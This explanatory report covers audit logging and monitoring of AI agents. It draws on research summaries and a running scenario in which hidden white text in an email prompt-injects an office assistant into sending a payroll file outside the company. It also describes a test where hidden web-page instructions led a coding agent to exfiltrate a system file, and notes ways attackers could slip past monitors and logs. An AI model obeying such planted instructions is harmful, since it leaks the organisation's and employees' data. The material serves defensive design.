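An agent that runs programs can do things that its framework does not record. The operating system has to carry out each of these actions on its own machine, which makes it a natural place for a second record. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, built a monitor of this kind with eBPF, a facility for running small, checked programs inside the core of the operating system. It requires no changes to the agent and works as follows:

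1. One set of probes attaches to the functions that encrypt and decrypt network traffic, and copies the agent's exchanges with the model while they are in readable form.
2. Another set records when programs start, open files or make network connections. A filter keeps only events from the agent and the programs it started.
3. Software links the two streams. It looks for actions within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model's reply, traces each program back to the agent that started it, and matches file names, addresses and commands in the reply with those in the action.
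4. A separate language model reads the linked events and judges whether they fit the agent's task.

In one test, the researchers asked a programming agent to build a project whose documentation led to a web page with hidden instructions. The agent read a system file that lists user accounts and sent it to an outside server. The monitor captured 521 events, merged them into 37, and traced the attack from the web page to the transfer. The second model rated the activity an attack with high confidence. An application log might have recorded only a successful "execute script" call, and an ordinary system log might have recorded only that a program opened a file.

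Zheng and colleagues measured how much the monitor slowed three tasks. Analysing a code repository took 3.4% longer, writing code 4.9% longer and compiling a project 0.4% longer. The average increase was 2.9%, but they ran each task only three times in each condition. The difference for compiling was a third of a second in a run of about 92 seconds, which could easily be chance.

The paper supports its detection claims with case studies and gives no false-alarm rate. The model in the last step also reads the attacker's text, which might steer it as the white text steered Corrin's assistant. On a server that runs forty copies of an agent, matching by timing could link one copy's reply to another's action, although tracing each program to the one that started it reduces this risk. Corrin could install such a monitor only on its own machines, not where a vendor hosts the agent.

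### Measuring what a record covers

*Auditable Agents* gives each of its five conditions two measures, so that a company can state how far a record falls short.

| Dimension | Auditor's question | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | *Action Coverage Rate*: share of relevant actions that have any entry. *Record Fidelity*: average share of the necessary fields present, counting only actions that have an entry |
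| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | *Lifecycle Phase Coverage*: share of phases, such as a retry or an approval, that appear in the record. *Gap Burden*: total length of the missing phases, in steps or time |
| Policy checkability | Can the auditor decide whether it complied? | *Structural Policy Decidability Rate*: share of rules that the record can decide. *Audit Detection Latency*: time from a violation until the record can reveal it |
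| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | *Attribution Completeness*: share of actions with a full delegation chain. *Attribution Chain Depth*: average length of the chain recovered |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | *Integrity Strength*: a level from 0 to 3. *Verification Cost*: time needed to check the whole record |

Lind's session contained five relevant actions: four tool calls and Owen Pryce's approval. If a log held the tool calls but not the approval, its Action Coverage Rate would be 4/5, or 0.8. If each entry needs a time, a tool name, arguments and a result, but all four entries lack the arguments, Record Fidelity would be 3/4, or 0.75. Corrin needs both figures because a log can include every action and still contain too little about any of them. The two measures of lifecycle coverage complement each other in the same way, since a record that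 covers nine of ten phases may be missing one step or many.

Nian and colleagues call a run auditable, for a given set of rules, if seven of the measures reach thresholds chosen by the company. Detection latency, chain depth and verification cost are diagnostic only. The paper gives no guidance on suitable thresholds, so two companies could both claim that their runs are auditable even if their records are very different.

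The formulas are also difficult to apply in practice, because calculating 4/5 requires knowing that there were five actions, and the log being checked lists only four. Engineers know the true number in a test because they plan the actions themselves, but in live operation they need an independent count, such as the gateway's.

A missing phase is similarly ambiguous. If a record contains no approval, it may be that no approval took place or that nobody logged it. Nian and colleagues suggest marking the start and end of each phase, but they treat the problem as unsolved. A start marker without an end marker would reveal an interruption, but a phase with neither marker would still go unnoticed.

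### When a missing field makes a rule uncheckable

An auditor who applies a rule to a record can get one of three results: comply, violate or undecidable, which the paper writes as ⊥. For example, to apply the rule "external email needs prior approval" to a message to an outsider, Nair needs the recipient, the time of sending, the approver's answer, the time of that answer, and a link between the approval and the message.

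The proposition in *Auditable Agents* states when such a rule becomes undecidable. Let π be the rule, F_π the set of fields it requires, and S_π the steps that could supply evidence, which must include at least one step. Let F̂(s; L) be the fields that an auditor can recover about step s from record L. Then:

**If some field f in F_π is missing from F̂(s; L) for every step s in S_π, then π(L) = ⊥.**

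The rule is decidable only if the fields recovered from all the relevant steps together include every field in F_π. Since f is in F_π, the rule cannot be decided if f is not recovered from any of those steps.

Suppose Corrin's approval service recorded Pryce's name and answer but not the time. Nair could not tell whether Pryce approved the email before or after it was sent. More entries of the same kind would not help her, and adding a time field on Wednesday would fix only later records.

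Nian and colleagues describe this as "not a deep result", and it depends heavily on the word "requires". An email from Lind to a colleague complies with the rule whatever the approval log contains, so that case can be judged from the recipient alone. The proposition applies to cases where the missing field could change the verdict. It is useful mainly at the design stage, when a company can write down its rules, list the fields each one needs, and compare the list with what its systems record.

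An auditor should distinguish an undecidable result from a violation. In another of Zhao's examples, a firm loses an hour of its authorization server's log during a storage migration, and one email from that hour has no approval in any surviving record. The approval may have been in the lost part, so reporting a violation would be a mistake. The auditor should report the email as undecidable and the lost log as a separate failure.

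### The evidence in *Auditable Agents*

Nian and colleagues support their case with three studies: a scan of code before deployment, a gate that checks actions as they happen, and an attempt to recover information after the logs are gone.

The scan covered six open-source agent projects and produced 617 security findings, including 269 classed as critical and 134 in the highest confidence tier. Almost two-thirds concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. These findings measure auditability only indirectly. The authors argue that a system without basic security is unlikely to produce trustworthy records, which is plausible, but a project could have many such weaknesses and a good log, or few weaknesses and a poor one.

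They also call the scan a conservative lower bound, but their appendix gives a reason to doubt that. A later version of the same tool produced 680 findings for OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, and automatically classed 615 of them as likely false positives. Most of those arose because OpenClaw deliberately trusts its extensions, so the proportion may not apply to the six projects, but it is still a reason not to rely on a raw count.

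The second study examined Aegis, a gate that inspects each tool call before it runs and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person. Over 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls took no more than 23.1 milliseconds. Users would not notice this delay, because a model usually takes between one and thirty seconds to reply. Aegis also wrote a signed and hash-chained record of each decision, so this study is the best evidence in the paper that a system can keep good records without a noticeable delay.

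The evidence on accuracy is weaker. Aegis stopped all 48 attacks chosen by the researchers, which reveals little about how it would handle an attacker who adapts to the gate. It wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). With so few errors, the true rate for similar calls could reasonably be anywhere from about 0.5% to 2.6%. At 1.2%, an assistant that makes 2,000 harmless calls a day would trigger 24 false alarms a day. Aegis also recorded the immediate caller more reliably than the full delegation chain.

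The third study used a method that slightly biases a model's word choices. Each agent gets its own hidden statistical pattern, and an auditor with the key can later estimate which agent wrote which part of a text. In groups of four to six agents, the method attributed between 81.8% and 86.7% of the text correctly. After the researchers removed all agent identifiers, this fell to between 21.5% and 24.5%, compared with 0% to 4.2% for the other methods tested. Random guessing among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time, so the result is weak if the study measured simple accuracy. The other methods scored well below chance, which suggests the measure may have been stricter.

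Such recovery would do little for Nair because it identifies who wrote a text, not who opened a file. It also works only if somebody added the patterns before the incident. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that no later analysis can restore a field that left no trace.

They also acknowledge that they developed all three tools themselves and never carried out a complete audit of any one system.

### How a hash chain reveals a change

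Nian and colleagues grade how well a record is protected on a scale of four levels. At level 0, people can change entries without leaving a trace. At level 1, the storage is append-only, which means people can add entries but can't delete or reorder old ones. Level 2 adds a hash chain, and level 3 adds digital signatures.

Append-only storage depends on the software and people that run it, since an administrator may be able to switch the restriction off. A hash chain lets others detect a change afterwards. Each entry's hash covers both its own content and the previous entry's hash:

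**h_i = H(h_(i-1) || r_i)**

Here r_i is the content of record i, h_(i-1) is the previous hash, || means joining the two, and H is the hash function. A real function such as SHA-256 takes too long to calculate by hand, so this example uses a toy one that squares a number, divides the square by 997 and keeps the remainder as three digits. Each record is a two-digit code. The first digit is the number of the tool call, and the second is 1 for allowed, 2 for denied, 3 for held or 4 for approved. The chain starts from 000.

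| Record | Code r_i | Previous hash joined to code | Hash h_i |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. First attempt to send denied | 32 | 00032 | 027 |
| 2. Second attempt held | 43 | 02743 | 687 |
| 3. Second attempt approved | 44 | 68744 | 407 |

Suppose somebody changes the first code from 32 to 31 on Tuesday night, so that the denial looks like permission. Nair's software recalculates the hash of 00031 and gets 961, but the log contains 027. If the intruder replaces 027 with 961, the second record fails, because 96143 hashes to 319 instead of 687. If the intruder corrects that too, the third record fails, because its hash becomes 603 instead of 407. Every repair moves the mismatch one record further along. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a design for authorising agents from a separate machine. Its verification reports the first broken link, so an investigator knows where to start.

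The toy hash has only 997 possible results, so anyone could find another record that gives the same one. Nobody knows a practical way to do this for SHA-256.

#### Why the end of the chain needs an anchor

If the intruder deletes record 3, which contains Pryce's approval, the remaining records still produce 027 and 687, so the shorter chain passes the check. There is no later record to expose the deletion. An intruder with full control could also edit a record, recalculate all three hashes, and leave a consistent chain ending in 603.

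Corrin can detect both with an anchor, a copy of the latest hash kept where the people who run the log cannot change it. If an outside service received "3 records, last hash 407" at 16:35 on Tuesday, a chain that ends in 603 or has only two records will not match it.

*AuthGuard-R* (2026), a security design for robots controlled by language models, notes that the interval between anchors determines how much recent history can be deleted without detection. If Corrin anchored its log at the start of every hour, somebody could remove the 16:33 approval at 16:50 and leave no sign. The design suggests anchoring after every privileged action where the risk is high. For Corrin, that would include every email that sends an attachment to an outside address.

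*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) anchors records in a blockchain, a ledger maintained jointly by many computers, and lists trusted timestamp services and public append-only logs as other options. The operator must not be able to rewrite the anchor. An append-only log inside the operator's own systems is not enough, because an outsider still has to trust the operator. A timestamp service would probably suit a company like Corrin better than a blockchain, since it requires less new infrastructure.

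#### What signatures add

A digital signature uses a private key to mark a record, and anyone with the matching public key can check the mark. An intruder without the private key can recalculate hashes but cannot sign the new chain. If the key is on the same server as the log, an intruder may get both in one break-in. A separate signing service that signs new entries but not changed versions of old ones reduces that risk.

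Each record has to be signed when the system writes it. If Corrin signed Tuesday's log on Wednesday morning, the signature would protect it from then on but could not prove that no one had altered it overnight.

A hash chain must also remain verifiable after legitimate deletions, such as the removal of old prompts that contain personal data. In the *aiAuthZ* design, the company clears the encrypted content but keeps the row and its hash, so later links can still be verified.

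### Why a valid chain can contain a false record

All these methods protect a record after it is written, but they do not test whether it was true. Dai and colleagues demonstrated this by adding a hash chain to aider, a programming agent, and making the agent write false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs. According to Zhao, a log kept outside the harness exposed the false records in all 28.

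The same study examined the code of sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept an append-only log written by the framework itself, and the other thirteen kept no such log. Language models made these judgements, and human annotators did not check this property, but a model from a second vendor also found no framework that qualified.

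*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) combines chained records with outside anchors but excludes completeness from its goals, because it protects only the events that reach the recorder. In *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, Sterling (2026) proves that the ledger in his architecture receives exactly one entry per decision. Agents in this architecture only propose changes, and a central component accepts or rejects each proposal. Only that component writes to the ledger. The proof does not cover the faithful recording of information from outside the system. If a mail server wrongly reported a delivery, the ledger could contain a perfectly ordered account based on a false report.

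### Noticing that records have stopped

A company can lose records without being attacked. A disk can fill up, a certificate can expire, or an update can rename a field so that the collector rejects every entry. These failures are easy to miss because an agent with broken logging looks the same as an idle one: no records arrive from either.

#### Sequence numbers

Each program that writes to the log should number its entries in sequence. If Corrin's log store receives entries 4,118, 4,119 and 4,121 from one copy of the assistant, the gap shows that 4,120 is late or lost. Each sequence needs to be tied to one running copy and its last restart, because a counter that begins again at 1 can otherwise look like a huge gap or a set of duplicates. Numbering cannot reveal that the newest entries are lost until a later one arrives, and it cannot reveal events that the software never tried to record,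 such as SWE-agent's missing replies.

#### Heartbeats

A heartbeat is an entry that a system sends at fixed intervals even when nothing has happened. It can also carry the latest sequence number and hash:

```json
{
  "record": "heartbeat",
  "writer": "office-assistant/copy-14",
  "restart": "b-77",
  "time": "2026-09-15T16:32:00Z",
  "last_sequence": 4121,
  "last_hash": "c83f...",
  "clock_offset_ms": -12
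}
```

The log store can now detect the loss of entry 4,121 within a minute, even if no other entry follows. If the store belongs to a separate team, each heartbeat also serves as a small anchor. The heartbeat must use the same route as the audit records, because a heartbeat with its own connection would keep arriving after that route failed.

The system that receives the logs must raise the alert, because a broken logger cannot report its own failure. Suppose Corrin expects a heartbeat every minute and raises an alert after three fail to arrive. Tuesday's attack took less than three minutes, from retrieving Delmar's email to delivering the payroll file, so it could have finished before the alert. A shorter limit would detect a broken logger sooner but cause more false alarms when the network is slow.

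A heartbeat proves only that the logger can send heartbeats. To test the whole path, Corrin can have the assistant open a harmless test file every hour, then check that the expected entry arrives with all its fields. This test would also catch an update that silently drops the tool's arguments from the log.

#### Clock error

Pryce's approval and the sending of the email are 1.608 seconds apart in the record, but different systems wrote the two times. If each clock may be wrong by up to one second, the combined error could reach two seconds, and the times alone cannot show whether the approval came first, as the rule requires. In general, two timestamps establish an order only if they are further apart than the sum of their possible errors.

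Companies reduce the error by synchronising all machines with a common time source. They should also log each machine's measured difference from that source, as the heartbeat does, and the time each entry reached the log store. A link between events shows their order more reliably than timestamps do. If the gateway releases an email only after receiving approval ev-907, and writes that identifier into its own entry, the approval came first whatever the clocks show.

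#### Separate permissions

The harness needs permission to add entries to the log store, but not to change or delete them. With those extra permissions, an attacker who takes control of the agent could use its account to erase the evidence. The people who run the assistant should not also administer the log store. This is easier to arrange if the company keeps the original logs in a separate repository, as the Australian Signals Directorate advises. Another account, used for nothing else, can delete records at the end of the retention period, and it should log the range of records it removes.

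#### Gaps in a vendor's log

Corrin cannot add sequence numbers to a log that a vendor writes. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* describes a 2025 fault that left some file access by Microsoft 365 Copilot out of customers' audit logs. Microsoft reportedly rated the fault "important" and fixed it on 17 August, but did not notify customers or assign it a public vulnerability number. The entry relies on a single report based on the account of the researcher who disclosed the fault. If that account is right, customers who relied on Copilot's log alone could not have known it was incomplete. A customer with a separate access log from the file store might have found the missing entries by comparing the two logs.

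#### What the agent should do without a log

Corrin also has to decide whether its assistant may keep working when it cannot write audit records. If the assistant stops, a full disk in the log store causes an outage for the whole office, and an attacker can cause one deliberately. If it keeps working, an attacker has a reason to disable logging first. As a compromise, Corrin could keep a short queue of entries on the agent's machine and, once the queue is full, block tool calls that open sensitive files, change data or send anything outside the company. Lind could still ask for help with the wording of a letter, but the agent could not open the payroll file until the log store was working again.

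## Prompt text, personal data and log volume

Corrin's record of the model call at 16:31:10 contains hashes and pointers, so Priya Nair can read the white text in Delmar's email only if Corrin stored it somewhere. Investigators generally want a company to keep all prompts, outputs and tool results. Privacy and security teams object that this puts secrets and personal data in one place.

Investigators' best argument for keeping prompt text is that nobody knows before an incident which sentence will matter. Google Cloud's *Observability for AI agent developers* describes telemetry as the only reliable way to inspect an agent's decisions, because the agent's reasoning is not deterministic. Prompt text can also protect employees. For example, it would help to clear Marta Lind.

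The same incident also provides the best argument against logging every full input. If the file tool returned the whole payroll sheet, the harness sent it to the model in the third call and again in the fourth and fifth. The log would then hold three copies of everyone's salary and expose them again, this time to any analyst or administrator with access to the log, even though Lind herself is not allowed to see the file. Employees also paste passwords, complaints and medical details into assistants, and a thief who gained access to the log would find all of this in one place, with names attached.

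These objections are mostly about who can read the text and for how long. Corrin can therefore keep the text and address many of the objections through how it stores it.

### Four designs

A *metadata-only* log describes each event without its content. Docker's AI governance records use this design. They identify the user, session, agent, target, policy rule, decision and any approval, but contain no prompts, agent output or parameter values. For a web request, they keep the path but omit the query string, the part of the address after the question mark. Omitting it protects personal data, but stolen data often travels there, so an investigator might learn where the data went but not what it was.

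Metadata can be personal too. Docker's records include the user's email address, and a file name such as "dismissal-letter-pryce.docx" suggests that someone named Pryce is being dismissed. Short records also need careful reading. Docker's sample record of a blocked request shows the decision "deny" but the enforcement mode "audit", which is Docker's name for observe-only mode.

OpenTelemetry, by contrast, lets companies turn on content capture. They can record the text in the trace itself, which the project considers suitable mainly for test systems, or store it elsewhere and record a reference to it, which the project recommends for production systems with sensitive data or high volume. In OpenTelemetry's *OpenAI Instrumentation*, a single setting covers prompts, completions, tool arguments and return values, so a company that wants to log only the recipients of emails needs extra code to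 remove the rest.

The other three designs handle content. *Redacted content* is the text after software has removed names, numbers and secrets. *Hashes* are fingerprints that replace the text. A *restricted content store* keeps the full text under separate permissions, and the SIEM receives only the metadata and a pointer to the text.

The designs differ on four of Nair's questions:

| Question | Metadata only | Redacted content | Hashes | Restricted store |
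|---|---|---|---|---|
| What exactly did Lind ask for? | No answer | Her words, with gaps | Can only confirm a wording that someone suggests | Her full words |
| What text was in the model's input? | The email's identifier at most | Most of the text | Whether a surviving copy of the email matches | The full text |
| To which addresses did the agent try to send the file? | Known only if the record has a field for the recipient | Both may read "[EMAIL]" | The two addresses differed; Nair can test a suspected one | Both addresses |
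| Did Delmar's message reach anyone else's assistant? | Perhaps, by message identifier | Perhaps, by searching the remaining text | Yes, if the text is identical | Yes, by searching other people's conversations |

She can answer her other questions, about versions, permissions, approvals and missing entries, from good metadata under any of the designs. Only the restricted store lets her answer all four questions in the table. The one advantage of hashes over the store is that Nair can use them to find other recipients of the email without reading anybody's prompts. Corrin should therefore use both the restricted store and hashes, with metadata in the SIEM.

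Splunk's *Audit Log*, the documentation for an assistant in Splunk's LogServ app, describes a log that uses different designs for different types of event. When a filter suspects that a user is trying to override the assistant's rules, the prompt still runs, and the log records the prompt's hash, its length and the groups of patterns it matched. When a filter blocks a search command written by the model, the log keeps the first 1,000 characters of the command. An analyst can use the hash to find every user who sent the same suspicious prompt, but cannot read the prompt itself. An attacker could also keep the harmful part of a long command out of the log by placing it after the thousandth character.

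### Why a plain hash can be reversed

Although a hash cannot be reversed directly, an attacker can hash every possible input until one matches. A nine-digit identity number has a billion possible values, so a computer that tests 100 million a second would find the number behind a logged hash in at most ten seconds. Staff at the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, also estimate that recovering a Social Security number from its hash takes seconds.

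Anything an attacker already knows about the original data reduces the number of guesses needed. Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority and EDPS Release Guidance on Hashing for Data Pseudonymization* gives the example of an attacker who knows that the hashes came from one operator's Spanish phone numbers. Guessing won't recover a long email unless the attacker already has most of it, but a redacted copy can supply that text. If Corrin stores "My identity number is [REMOVED]" next to a plain hash of the original sentence, the attacker has only nine digits left to guess.

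One remedy is a salt, a random value that the software adds to the input before hashing. A salt prevents an attacker from preparing one table that reverses every hash. But if the software stores the salt beside the hash, the attacker can still search for each number separately, in ten seconds each.

A keyed hash also mixes in a secret:

**plain: t = H(x)  keyed: t = HMAC(k, x)**

Here x is the identity number, t is the value in the log, k is a secret key, and HMAC is a standard way to combine a key with a hash function. An attacker without k cannot test any candidate identity number, and a random 256-bit key has far too many possible values to try. Corrin can still see that two records concern the same number, because the same x and k always give the same t.

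The hashes protect the numbers only as long as the key stays secret. Corrin should keep the key in a separate service that computes hashes on request, limits the request rate and logs each use. At ten requests a second, trying a billion numbers through that service would take more than three years. Changing the key every month limits what a stolen key exposes, but Nair would then need the old keys to match values across months.

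A keyed hash is still a persistent label for a person. The FTC alleged that BetterHelp, an online counselling service, sent hashed email addresses to Facebook, knowing that Facebook would match them to users. SCL's *EDPB adopts pseudonymisation guidelines and provides guidance on cooperation with competition authorities* explains that, under the European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines, data remains personal if the company or someone else can link it back to a person. If an outside provider runs the SIEM, Corrin can use a different key for the records it sends to that provider. ICTRecht's *Pseudonymisation* describes separate pseudonyms for outside recipients as a way to limit the damage of a breach, provided the key has not leaked as well.

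### Redaction errors

Redaction software misses some secrets, such as a password written in an ordinary sentence, and removes some harmless text that resembles a secret, such as a nine-digit invoice number.

Even a low error rate in redaction software can leave many secrets in the log. If employees make 1,000 requests a day that contain a secret and the software misses 3% of them, the log gains 30 exposed secrets a day, or almost 11,000 a year. A company should therefore restrict access to redacted logs as well.

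Removing too much can destroy evidence. Software that replaces every email address with "[EMAIL]" would hide the only difference between the agent's two attempts to send the payroll file. Numbered placeholders such as "[EMAIL-1]" and "[EMAIL-2]" would preserve the difference, and a keyed hash of each address would let Nair check whether another session used the same address. The record should also include the number of items the software removed, as Splunk's does, so that she knows the text has gaps.

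Redaction has to happen before the text is written anywhere, because copies in queues and forwarders may survive a later clean-up. OpenTelemetry's design allows early redaction because its upload code can change the messages before uploading them. The instrumentation should then record the changed version.

### Running a restricted store

Google Cloud's *Collect and view multimodal prompts and responses* shows how a restricted store works:

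1. The instrumentation writes the system instructions, input and output of a model call to separate files in a storage bucket.
2. It writes a log entry with a pointer to each file.
3. An analyst opens the trace for the call, and the software follows the pointers.
4. The storage service checks the analyst's permissions on the bucket. Without them, the analyst sees an error instead of the text.

Google Cloud recommends a bucket over log entries for two further reasons. Customers can delete a single conversation from a bucket but cannot delete a single log entry, and a log entry can hold only 256 KiB. The logging service rejects larger entries and discards their data.

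For the model call that led to the payroll file, Corrin's SIEM would receive something like this:

```json
{
  "record": "model_call",
  "session": "s-20931",
  "step": 2,
  "requester": "marta.lind",
  "content": {
    "input": "store/in-88213",
    "output": "store/out-88213",
    "input_keyed_hash": "41d9...",
    "upload": "confirmed",
    "delete_after": "2026-12-14",
    "legal_hold": false
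  }
}
```

The "upload" field is needed because the text a pointer refers to may be missing. According to OpenTelemetry's *GenAI Util*, the project's Python code drops new uploads when its queue is full, by default at 20, and catches errors in the upload code so that they never interrupt the application. This keeps the assistant running, but an attack during a storage fault could leave metadata without text. Google's example names the pointer "gen_ai.input.messages_ref", while OpenTelemetry's code for OpenAI names it "gen_ai.input.messages.ref", so a search for one name would miss the other.

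#### Logging the readers

The system should also log each time someone opens a stored conversation, recording the person's name, the time, the conversation and the case number that justified access. Some systems, including AWS's CloudTrail, do not log this access by default. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google Cloud links Gemini Enterprise logs to BigQuery* that Google's setup for its Gemini Enterprise assistant has a table for data-access logs, separate from those for prompts and outputs.

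The access log can itself be sensitive. If an analyst searches the store for "pregnant" and a colleague's name, the search terms reveal almost as much as the prompt would. Corrin should let few people read these logs and exclude the analysts whose access is under review.

#### Monitoring employees

A prompt store contains questions that employees might not ask a manager, such as those about illness, a pay dispute or how to resign. Once the store exists, someone will probably propose using it to measure performance. Employees who expect their managers to read their prompts may switch to private accounts, for which Corrin has no records.

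Corrin can limit this by tying access to an alert. Nair's alert would give her access only to session s-20931, and she would need a new reason to read Lind's other conversations. The SIEM could also show a keyed hash instead of Lind's name until an analyst opens a case.

These limits have to cover metadata. The time Owen Pryce spends on each approval screen helps Corrin judge whether its approval step works, but Corrin could also use it in his annual review. Corrin could calculate the figure for all approvers together and look at an individual's time only after an incident.

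#### Deletion requests and legal holds

Suppose one of Corrin's employees asks in November that every copy of her salary created by the leak be deleted. Corrin's lawyers have meanwhile placed session s-20931 under a legal hold, an instruction to preserve material that may become evidence. Deleting the copies would destroy evidence, but ignoring the request would leave her salary in the store indefinitely.

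The hold should cover only named sessions, so that ordinary deletion continues for the rest of the store. For the held session, Corrin can record the request, restrict access to the people working on the case, set a date to review the hold, and delete the text when the hold ends. The applicable law determines which duty prevails in a given case.

Corrin also has to find every copy, including those in backups. Encrypting each conversation with its own key would let Corrin make all copies unreadable at once by destroying that key. A plain hash left after the deletion could still reveal her salary, because there are few enough plausible salaries to try them all. Corrin also has to search pseudonymised data, because under the European draft guidelines people keep their right of access to it unless the company shows that it cannot identify them, according to PPC Land's *European data regulators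 release updated pseudonymisation guidelines for 2025*.

### Estimating the volume

The following figures are assumptions. Corrin's assistant has 5,000 users who each make 20 requests a day, and each request needs 8 model calls and 6 tool calls. A metadata record takes 2 KB, and the content of a model call averages 60 KB.

| Step | Calculation | Result per day |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 5,000 × 20 | 100,000 |
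| Model calls | 100,000 × 8 | 800,000 |
| Tool calls | 100,000 × 6 | 600,000 |
| Metadata | 1,400,000 × 2 KB | 2.8 GB |
| Content | 800,000 × 60 KB | 48 GB |

Most of the 48 GB is repeated text. OpenTelemetry's field for input messages holds the chat history sent to the model, so if a request makes eight model calls, the log contains the user's question eight times.

Suppose the system prompt and tool definitions take 24 KB, and each call adds 8 KB of new text, which all later calls repeat. The first call then contains 32 KB and the eighth 88 KB. For n calls, the total in KB is:

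**24n + 8 × n(n + 1) / 2**

For eight calls this gives 480 KB, an average of 60 KB per call. Because of the n² term, sixteen calls would produce 1,472 KB, about three times as much. From around the thirtieth call, the content of a single call would no longer fit into one Google Cloud log entry.

Corrin can avoid the repetition by storing each distinct block of text once, under its hash, and listing the hashes in each call's record. A request with eight calls then adds 64 KB of new text, so 100,000 requests add 6.4 GB a day instead of 48 GB. The system prompt and tool definitions add 24 KB the first time and are stored again only when somebody changes them. OpenTelemetry's Python package already stores system instructions this way, using their hash as the file name and checking whether the file exists before uploading it.

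The saving disappears if the blocks differ. A system prompt that includes the current time would add as much as 2.4 GB a day unless Corrin stored the template and the inserted values separately. The file names for users' text should be keyed hashes, since someone could guess a short message and confirm it against a plain hash. Shared blocks also complicate deletion. If Delmar's email is part of three sessions, deleting one session must not remove the text from the other two, particularly if one of them is under a legal hold.

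### Why random sampling loses attacks

A random sample of traces works well for measuring performance. A 1% sample of Corrin's traffic contains 1,000 requests a day. If 2% of all requests fail, the failure rate in the sample will usually be between about 1.1% and 2.9%, which is accurate enough to detect a serious fault.

An attack may be a single request, and a 1% sample has a 99% chance of missing it. Even if the attacker's email reached ten employees' assistants, the sample would have only about a 10% chance of keeping at least one of the ten requests. Sampling individual records is even worse, because Corrin's detection rule needs both the denied attempt and the successful one, and a 1% sample would keep both in only 1 in 10,000 cases.

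Software that samples calls as they start cannot select the suspicious ones. The fields OpenTelemetry lists for that decision are the operation, provider, model, and server address and port, which would all be the same for Lind's request as for a harmless one. Corrin could instead decide at the end of each call and keep every request with a denial, an approval or an outside recipient. But this would keep records only of the kinds of attack somebody foresaw, and some attacks, such as EchoLeak, involve no denied access.

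Corrin should therefore keep the metadata for every request, which takes up only 2.8 GB a day, and sample only its performance traces. OpenTelemetry recommends running the upload code whether or not a trace is sampled, so Corrin can keep the text for every request too. The audit record should hold the pointer to that text, because sampling discards 99% of the traces that could otherwise hold it.

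### Hot and cold storage

Hot storage keeps records indexed, so searches take seconds. Cold storage costs much less per gigabyte, but retrieval can take hours and may carry a fee. Prices vary by provider and region, so the comparison below uses assumed prices of $0.20 per GB per month for hot storage and $0.01 for cold. It shows Corrin's monthly cost once it has accumulated a year of records.

| Data | Size | All hot | Newest 90 days hot, the rest cold |
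|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 1,022 GB | $204 | $58 |
| Content with all repetition | 17,520 GB | $3,504 | $996 |
| Content stored as distinct blocks | 2,336 GB | $467 | $133 |

At these prices, storing each block once saves more than moving old content to cold storage, and the two savings combine. If the SIEM supplier charged for each gigabyte received, the totals would change and Corrin would have another reason to send it only metadata.

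Nair needs Tuesday's records within minutes, so they have to be in hot storage. She could wait a few hours for older records, which matter when an attack has a long delay, such as when an assistant acts on a memory entry that somebody planted five months earlier.

Deleting the content after 90 days, instead of moving it to cold storage, would save Corrin only another $18 a month. The reason to delete it early is privacy, which Corrin has to weigh against the chance of discovering an incident after the content is gone. Google Cloud, where logs last 30 days by default, advises customers to give the content and the log entries the same retention period. Splunk recommends two years for audit records used in compliance reviews, which is a long time to keep everyone's prompts. If Corrin keeps metadata longer than content, it should log the date of each deletion so that an investigator who finds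 a pointer to missing content can tell whether it was deleted on schedule.

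## What laws, standards and official guidance require

Corrin chose to delete prompt text after 90 days and keep metadata for longer based on cost, privacy and the needs of investigators. The law may dictate part of that choice, depending on what the assistant does and where Corrin uses it.

When vendors and consultants call a logging practice "required", they may mean that it comes from a binding duty, a standard or guidance. A *binding duty* comes from a law or regulation, and an authority can penalise an organisation that ignores it. A *standard* contains numbered requirements that an auditor can check one by one, but nobody has to follow it unless a law or contract requires it. *Guidance* is advice that a company may reject, though it might later have to explain why to a court or an insurer. The same document can have a different status for different organisations. NIST's catalogue of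 security controls binds US federal agencies, may bind their suppliers by contract, and is only advice for a private manufacturer like Corrin.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act contains the most direct legal duties on AI logs, but they cover only systems the Act classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as selecting job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and identifying people by their faces at a distance. AI is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that needs an outside assessment under a product law listed in Annex I.

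An assistant that summarises suppliers' emails normally falls under neither annex. If Corrin began using it to rank job applicants, the system would become high-risk. Corrin might then count as its *provider* (the organisation that develops a system or markets it under its own name) as well as its *deployer* (the organisation that uses it). Providers and deployers have separate logging duties.

#### What Article 12 covers

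Article 12 is a duty about design. According to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must "technically allow for" the automatic recording of events throughout its lifetime. It must be able to record events that are relevant for:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or may undergo a substantial modification (broadly, an unplanned change that affects its compliance or its intended purpose);
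- the provider's monitoring of the system after it goes on sale;
- the deployer's monitoring of the system in operation.

For most high-risk systems, the article lists no fields, so the provider has to work out which events are relevant to the system's intended purpose. A log for a hiring agent should probably include the model's version, to show when the system changed. But the article does not mention the person who made a request, the prompt, the retrieved documents or the rule that allowed an action.

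*Recital 71*, in the Act's explanatory introduction, presents records mainly as a means of assessing compliance and monitoring products on the market. Priya Nair has a different task, and such records may not be enough for it. A log could show that a hiring agent was working within its intended purpose but omit the sentence in an applicant's CV that manipulated it.

#### The fields for remote biometric identification

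The Act is more specific about systems that identify people at a distance, typically by comparing their faces with a database. Their logs must contain at least:

1. the start and end date and time of each use;
2. the reference database against which the system checked the input;
3. the input data for which the search led to a match;
4. the identity of the people who verified the result.

If a police force compares 40,000 faces at a railway station with a watchlist and gets 12 matches, the minimum log would contain the 12 matching images but not the other 39,988. This protects passers-by from having their faces stored, but an auditor could not then use the log to find people the system missed. The minimum log also would not have to include the officer who ordered the search or the similarity score required for a match.

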